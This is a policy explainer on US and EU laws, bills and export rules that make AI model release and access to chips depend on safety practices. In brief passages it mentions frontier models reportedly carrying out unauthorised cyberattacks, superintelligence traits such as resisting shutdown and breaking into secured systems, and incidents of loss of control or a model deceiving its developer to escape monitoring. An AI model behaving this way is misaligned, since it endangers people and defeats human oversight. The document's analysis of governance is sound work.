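# Making AI deployment and compute access depend on safety practices: what legislatures can require and how their commitments interact with the executive's

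## What is a safety condition, and who can make a binding promise about AI?

A safety condition on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that lets a developer release an AI model or use large amounts of computing power only if the developer meets stated safety requirements. Regulators have long applied such rules to medicines and aircraft, but rules for AI are recent and patchy. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable models. As of July 2026, the US Congress had reached no consensus on a federal framework (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

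Most AI risk management is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is a document setting out what a company will do if its models reach dangerous capabilities. Presidents and ministers also negotiate about AI with companies and foreign governments, and some of what they agree has no legal force unless a legislature acts. Whether a safety promise will hold therefore depends a good deal on who made it and in what form.

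### Frontier models, compute and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, program, analyse images and do much else. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two, which makes "frontier" a hard term to use in a law. A company needs to know whether a law covers its model, ideally before it pays to train it. Lawmakers have therefore looked for something they can measure, and have mostly chosen the amount of compute used in training.

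Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, which a developer may own or rent as a cloud service. In training, the developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers call running the finished model "inference". *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the latter enough to supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

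A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Computation is counted in operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and the best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers usually train in, so one chip would take more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Developers reach it in weeks or months by using tens of thousands of chips at once.

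The 10^26 figure comes from the executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote something more detailed. No model on the market had reached it at the time. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to reach it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, roughly twenty times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

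California's legislature then adopted that number in SB 53, which AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The statute defines a frontier model as one that has broad training data, many possible uses, and more than 10^26 operations of training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, though a developer may try to show that the presumption is wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

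Training compute is a useful basis for a threshold because models tend to become more capable as it grows, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations* also notes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) therefore treats a threshold as a way to select models for closer scrutiny, not as proof that those models are dangerous.

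The number is becoming less useful even as a filter. It once covered no one, but in May 2025 Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (about 10 and 80 in its slower and faster scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. It can also miss models that matter. Better methods yield the same capability from less training compute, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to the growing importance of compute that developers spend after the initial training stage, including compute for running the model (inference). *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that regulators have no independent technical means of checking the training figure and rely on what developers report.

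How much damage this does depends on the rest of the law. California's revenue test keeps the number of heavily regulated companies small however many models cross the threshold, but it doesn't help regulate a small company with a cheap and very capable model. Who can revise the threshold also matters. The European Commission can amend its own, while California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

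Crossing a threshold can also have different consequences. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and separated "strict" thresholds, above which an activity would be illegal, from "regulated" ones, above which it would need a licence or monitoring. Only four gave figures, and their strict limits on training ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

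### Four kinds of safety condition

The most useful way to sort safety conditions is by when they act.

A law can require developers to get approval before releasing a model. For example, a hypothetical law could say, "No company may release a model trained with more than 10^27 operations until the national AI agency has approved its test results." If the agency does nothing, the model stays off the market, so delay hurts the developer. Approval can also be required before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments authorise developers to train potentially risky frontier systems only if they submit to oversight.

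A law can impose continuing duties backed by penalties. The developer needs nobody's permission to release a model, but it must keep doing certain things and pays if it stops. For example, a law could require a developer to test its frontier model every six months for help with biological weapons, or pay $1 million for each missed test. SB 53 imposes duties of this kind. In AGORA's text, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day of release. That last duty comes close to a condition on release, but no official has to approve the report. Duties like these are safety conditions in a looser sense than an approval rule, because an unsafe model can reach the public before the developer is fined. If the fine is small,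 a rich company may treat it as a cost of business.

Emergency suspension leaves a model on the market until an official orders otherwise, as in this rule: "The minister may order a developer to switch off a model for 30 days if it has escaped the developer's control." The bill that Roll Call described would give the US Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suspension places the lightest burden on developers in ordinary times, but it depends most on officials in a crisis, since they have to notice the problem quickly. It also works poorly once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because people who have downloaded them can keep running the model.

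Conditions on an input limit access to something a developer needs, such as chips, cloud services, land or public money. For example, a law could let a data centre on federal land rent more than 10,000 chips only to customers with an audited safety plan. Such conditions can apply before a model exists, and they give someone other than the developer, here the data centre's owner, the job of checking compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest AI chips depend on joining a safety regime. So far, legislators have mostly not regulated suppliers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's law place duties only on developers, whereas an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have covered compute providers and auditors.

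A single law can combine several of these. For example, it might impose continuing duties on every frontier developer and reserve a power of suspension.

### Who can promise what

The sentence "outside experts will test our models before release" could appear in a statute, a company's blog post or a summit communiqué, and its force would differ in each. The table shows how the main instruments work in the United States. Other countries divide the powers differently.

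| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, normally with the president's or governor's signature | Everyone it covers, including officials | The legislature, by a new statute; courts, if it breaches the constitution |
| Regulation | An agency, using power from a statute | The companies and people it covers | The agency, through a set procedure; the legislature; courts |
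| Executive order | The president | Federal officials; private parties only where the constitution or a statute supplies the power | The same or a later president, at once; Congress, if the order rests on power it delegated; courts |
| Company-specific order | An agency, relying on an existing statute | The company it names | The agency; courts |
| Voluntary company commitment | The company | Nobody in law, unless a statute, contract or regulator's decision gives it force | The company |
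| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | The United States, towards the other parties | The parties together, or one of them by withdrawing |
| Executive agreement | The president, without that Senate vote | The United States, towards the other parties | The parties together, or one of them by withdrawing |
| Non-binding instrument | Officials of two or more governments | Nobody in law | Any of the governments, at any time |

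Domestic instruments that are quicker to make are generally easier to undo. An agency can write and update a regulation more easily than Congress can pass a law. *Legal Considerations* argues that because statutes are harder to pass, they have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to overturn. Executive orders are the quickest to make and the easiest to undo. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers granted by Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* draws on congressional research to explain that regulations survive a change of president somewhat better than executive orders, because repeal takes time and must follow required procedures.

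The federal reporting duty tied to the 10^26 threshold lost its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Eight months later, California put the same threshold into a statute, where only the state's legislature can change it.

An order aimed at one company is the narrowest instrument, but it can still have wide effects. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, barring foreign nationals from accessing them. Roll Call reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

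Voluntary commitments can become legally binding, although they look like the weakest entry in the table. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it has published, so breaking what was once a voluntary promise now exposes the company to civil penalties. The European Commission can act more directly, by issuing a decision that makes binding any commitments a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the EU's AI Office. In both cases the company chooses much of what it promises, and a legislature has made it possible to enforce the promise.

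A treaty or executive agreement binds the United States, but often it puts no duty on a company until Congress passes a law to carry it out. A president may base an executive agreement on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). For non-binding instruments, including a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers in every statement of legal authority it published through July 2026. An amendment that Congress passed in 2022, and that the department began to carry out in October 2023, requires the department to send Congress the more significant non-binding texts, with an exception for defence and intelligence matters. Congress does not have to approve them.

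Under this division of labour, a legislature can make rules but does not negotiate international agreements. In the United States, the Constitution gives the main responsibility for these agreements to the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018). The executive that negotiates an agreement often cannot change domestic law or bind its successor.

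Suppose American and Chinese negotiators agreed that neither country would allow a model above some threshold to be released without outside tests. The president could sign the agreement, but if no statute let an agency block a release, American compliance would depend on the goodwill of a few companies or on an ambitious reading of some older law, and the next president could abandon the agreement. Congress could fix this by requiring the tests in law. But it could not make China do the same, and the law would bind American developers whether or not Chinese developers faced an equivalent requirement.

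A statute would not make the promise permanent either, since a later Congress can repeal it. But a statute is harder to undo than an executive order, which a president can revoke alone. Repeal takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

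## How do laws and bills tie the release of AI models to safety practices?

No US statute requires an official to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. California, New York and Illinois make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the company still decides when to release. Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, up to prison terms for building superintelligence, and Congress has passed none of them. These are the main designs, from the strictest to the lightest:

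| Measure | What triggers it | Main duty | Who decides on release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Superintelligence; for the pause, more than 10^25 operations | Do not build superintelligence; pause other advanced systems | Nobody may release superintelligence; a new federal department would review the rest | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing | The developer, provided it takes part | At least $1 million a day |
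| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Publish a safety framework; pay for audits and outside assessments | The developer, except in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In California and New York, mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; in Illinois, also pay for audits | The developer | In California and New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |

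### A ban, and a pause until a regulator has rules

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence unless a new act of Congress allowed it, and pause the development of other advanced AI until a federal system of safety rules and reviews was working. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules and review models, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also instruct the executive to negotiate with other countries.

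The threshold for the pause is low enough to cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^25 operations to train. A company that wanted to train another model of that size would have to wait until the new department had opened and written its rules, even if the model were harmless. The industry would have a strong reason to want the department running quickly, and anyone who wants a permanent pause would have a reason to block its funding.

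A different difficulty with the ban is defining superintelligence. The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, which a prosecutor could not easily prove in court, so the bill lists traits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions the abilities to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut the AI down.

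Some current models seem to come close to part of this list. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. A supporter could fairly answer that a ban should cover models that break into secured systems, but would then be conceding that the bill may reach products already on sale. If it does, legislators would be voting on much more than a precaution against a future technology.

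Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are in committee. Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower ban, according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring. His bill would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs more capable AI, until federal safeguards are in place.

### Compulsory government testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, which could include the code, training data and model weights. A developer could not deploy the system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty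 of at least $1 million a day.

A developer complies with S. 2938 by taking part in the department's tests, and it does not have to pass them. Suppose the testers found that a model gave useful help with making a nerve agent. If the developer had cooperated fully, the prohibition on deployment would not apply, and the developer could release the model the next day. The department could warn the public or Congress, but S. 2938 would not let it block the release.

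A reasonable argument for starting this way is that a pass mark needs a test that people trust, and legislators would be choosing one before the government had tested many frontier models itself. The bill would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly including licensing, within about a year. But a dangerous model might reach the public in the meantime.

The fine is unusual because the bill sets a minimum and no maximum. A developer that ignored the programme for a year would owe at least $365 million, and a judge could not reduce the fine below that. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like every other pending bill, it lapses if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

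### The FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would impose continuing duties that increase with the developer's size. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed regulations.

The bill sorts companies into three tiers:

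- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

The bill adds up the money over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, so the middle tier starts far below California's threshold of $500 million in a single year.

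A company must meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay at the bottom. It would have to report incidents and publish a report on any frontier model it released, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets the office raise the thresholds but not lower them. The same rule applies to the compute threshold. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

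Now take two companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months a start-up has had $60 million in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI development, which makes it a large frontier developer. A giant has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion, which makes it a very large one. Both must do the following:

- Write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks. The framework has to explain how the company sets its risk thresholds and how it decides whether to deploy a model.
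- Hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the company followed that framework, and publish the findings with any sensitive parts blacked out.
- Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its release, including the results of risk assessments.
- Report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.
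- Send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models that the company uses internally.
- Register by filing a statement of the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

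The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a bad framework can still pass. If the start-up promised only to run one weak test before each release, and ran it every time, the auditor would have no deviation to report. The Under Secretary's regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and how much the audit improves safety would depend largely on how demanding those requirements are.

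Only the giant must retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is loose, because a very useful model could meet it despite posing a serious danger. The bill leaves much of the method to the verifiers, who propose their own benchmarks when they apply for a licence.

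The verifier must report at least every six months. Suppose it sends the giant and the Under Secretary a report on 1 March, and the report recommends better protection against misuse for cyberattacks. The deadlines would then run as follows:

- By 15 March, 14 days after receiving the report, the giant tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- By 22 March, seven days after receiving that reply, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
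- By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, the giant sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment by then.

The next assessment would be due by 1 September. If the verifier learned in May that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file an extra report. The company's response and the verifier's opinion on that response would then have to reach the Under Secretary within another 21 days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

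Although these deadlines are short, the system would take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Existing giants would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, which would have six months to deliver its first report. Even if the office issued a licence the day its rules were ready, about two years could pass between enactment and the first compulsory assessment. Frontier developers would probably release several generations of models in that time.

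### What a poor assessment does

A poor assessment would not by itself stop a release. Suppose the company had planned to launch its next model on 10 March, nine days after receiving the critical report and before its reply was due. It could still do so as long as it published the required report on the new model. If the verifier judged the reply inadequate on 22 March, the Under Secretary would receive that opinion, but the model would stay on the market.

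Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, missing a reply or misrepresenting the facts in its report to the Under Secretary. The list of violations doesn't include rejecting the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers, so it probably doesn't let the Under Secretary force changes on a developer.

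Under the bill, as in California, a condition on release can become binding only through the developer's own framework. Suppose the giant's framework included the sentence, "We will not deploy a model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help." If the giant released such a model anyway, it would break federal law, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. The weakness is that the company writes the sentence, and a company that expects trouble will write a vaguer one. The Under Secretary might be able to demand firmer promises through the minimum requirements for frameworks, though a developer would probably challenge that in court.

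Publicity may add some pressure, because customers, insurers and journalists would be able to read at least a summary of every assessment. The verifier also has a reason to be candid. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if the models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule eases the usual worry that auditors depend on the companies that hire them, but doesn't remove it, because the developer still chooses its verifier and a strict one may lose clients. Congress's audit office would have to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

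A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could consider an emergency order suspending the model.

The penalties would also affect companies unequally. The ordinary maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is about six times what the start-up earned in three years, but only about 6% of the giant's revenue over three years. A company much bigger than the giant might find the fine cheaper than delaying a product.

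The bill also flatly prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration statement. This is formally a condition on release, but the statement contains no safety information, and the penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

### The June draft and Anthropic's bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. The draft also covered research, education and the workforce, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged that its frontier-model rules mattered most to many developers and deployers.

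The draft already contained the main parts of the later bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes safety reports before release, licensed verifiers and fines of $1 million per violation. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, would have issued the licences. An outline from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the draft would also have established CAISI in law and had it write voluntary standards for AI security. The FRONTIER Act instead gives the licensing to the new Under Secretary. This means the same body does not have to write voluntary guidance with developers and oversee the verifiers who inspect them, but it requires building a new office.

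Obernolte and Trahan tightened several duties in the seven weeks between the draft and the FRONTIER Act. The draft measured a developer's size by revenue alone, so a laboratory with no sales would have had no duties, however much it spent. The FRONTIER Act puts some duties on every developer above 10^26 operations and counts spending in the higher tiers. It also cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. But it omits the draft's protections for whistleblowers. This is a serious loss because the system relies on companies to report their own failures, and when a company doesn't, an employee may be the only person who can reveal the failure.

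In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, and the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

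The lack of a licence for evaluators is probably the difference that most affects a developer's everyday duties. An official who licenses evaluators can exclude any that are incompetent or beholden to developers, and can threaten the rest with the loss of their business. Without licensing, a developer can pick any evaluator that offers the service, and a lenient evaluator risks only its reputation. The argument against licensing is that it is slow and few organisations yet have the skills, so a strict licensing office might leave developers with nobody to hire. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by starting the time limit for assessments only when a licensed verifier has room for a client.

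### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the pieces of the June draft could form a single bill ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven bills carrying most of the rest of the draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

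By the end of November, the two sponsors may no longer have been working from the same text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released the new bill's text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

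A December vote on the FRONTIER Act now looks unlikely, and a new version in the next Congress looks more plausible. Democrats will control both houses from January. Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure alongside his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The president is the main obstacle. AP reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and that the accord he signed with the heads of the leading AI companies in September is voluntary.

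Overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Those votes will be harder to get for a bill that Obernolte has abandoned.

### The state laws

The state laws are lighter, and two of them are not yet in force. A third, California's SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and its continuing duties were a model for the federal bill. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the law protects employees who report such risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

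New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the state has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

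Illinois's law, SB 315, goes furthest in checking developers' practices. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the federal rules would displace closely related parts of all three laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

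The state laws impose light requirements partly because governors resisted stricter versions. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and were modelled on California's law.

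## How can access to chips, cloud computing and data centres be tied to safety practices?

The US government already decides who abroad may buy the most advanced AI chips, so it could in principle refuse them to developers with poor safety practices, but its rules depend mostly on where a customer has its headquarters.

### Why compute is a usable control point

Unlike algorithms and model weights, which people can copy in minutes, chips have to be manufactured, and few companies can make advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Nearly all of these chips depend on American technology, and on that basis the United States claims control over chips made abroad as well.

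The chips are also housed in buildings that are hard to hide. According to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026), a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Its owner therefore needs a large power supply and usually several permits.

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a rule can exempt small buyers. At peak speed, 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, while 50,000 would need a little over three weeks. Real training would take two or three times longer because it runs well below peak speed. A regulator that monitored only purchases of several thousand chips or more would ignore almost every university and start-up but still see nearly everyone able to train a frontier model.

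### Where the control weakens

Companies that cannot buy chips can still use them by renting data centre capacity. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Smuggling is another source of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. If those chips were as fast as H100s and sat in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in under three weeks at half their peak speed. They probably went to many buyers, but the estimate suggests that smuggling can supply enough chips for a computation of that size. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China (Asianet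 Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Senate has since passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information brings in, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

The control weakens as training requires fewer chips, just as a compute threshold does. A developer that once needed 50,000 chips and now needs 5,000 may fall below the size that the regulator monitors.

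Compute controls are least effective for models that already exist, because running one copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. US officials accepted this limitation in January 2025 when they declined to control the weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because copies were already in use around the world.

### Export licences for chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, licenses chip exports. It can approve an exporter's application, refuse it or attach conditions. To make approval depend on safety practices, BIS would have to judge the foreign developer's practices itself or rely on an auditor. Its staff know a lot about smuggling and military end uses, but would need help from a body such as CAISI to assess whether a developer had tested its model properly.

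Refusing an export licence would seriously penalise a foreign developer that depended on American chips, but it would not affect an American developer that trains its models in Texas, because that company exports nothing. Several of the leading frontier developers are American, so this is the main limit on export law as a safety tool.

Whether a chip sale needs a licence currently depends on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a list that includes China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May that this requirement covers the companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Sales to a Chinese company's laboratory in Germany would therefore need a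 licence even if the laboratory had excellent safety practices, and under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) officials would start from a presumption of refusal. Sales to a Canadian laboratory would not need a licence, even if it never tested its models.

Export rules can require independent testing, but so far the tests have covered hardware, not what the buyer's models can do. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for selling certain chips to China. These included requirements that an outside laboratory examine every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed, and that the buyer screen its remote users.

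### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration came closest to a worldwide system of conditions on compute in its last week in office, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, and also to send abroad the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It then sorted the world into three groups:

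- Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Britain, could generally get chips in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, faced a presumption of refusal.
- Every other country had a quota for 2025 to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS could double it if the country's government promised to protect the chips.

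A data centre operator could exceed the quota by becoming a "validated end user", which meant meeting demanding security requirements. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the operator met federal security standards. The operator had to vet its staff and account for its chips twice a year. It also had to keep guards on patrol or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and its server rooms could not have windows.

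The operator also had to make the weights of the largest models hard to steal. It had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection, with stricter rules for any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months. For a model with one terabyte of weights, the threshold is about 64 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

These requirements mattered for safety because a thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But they did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or plan for bad results. An operator could meet every requirement while renting its chips to a developer that tested nothing. The rule addressed dangerous capabilities mainly by slowing the spread of the largest clusters and newest models, which BIS argued would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards.

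The system also let the executive bargain with other governments. A government could get a bigger quota by giving security assurances, and local companies could become validated end users only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. Officials could have negotiated dozens of such arrangements without a new law from Congress.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The formal rescission came only in November 2026. An instruction to enforcement staff therefore ended the rule in practice after four months, although it formally lasted 22 months and regulations are supposed to be harder to undo than executive orders.

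### The Chip Security Act

Congress is now close to adding its own condition on exported chips, which concerns their location. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require AI chips sent abroad to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them illegally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of it that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, would allow several methods, including inspections, sworn inventories and software that checks a chip's location.

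The software has a server in a known place send a message to the chip and measure how long the reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most five milliseconds each way. Even light covers only 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because a congested network could also cause it.

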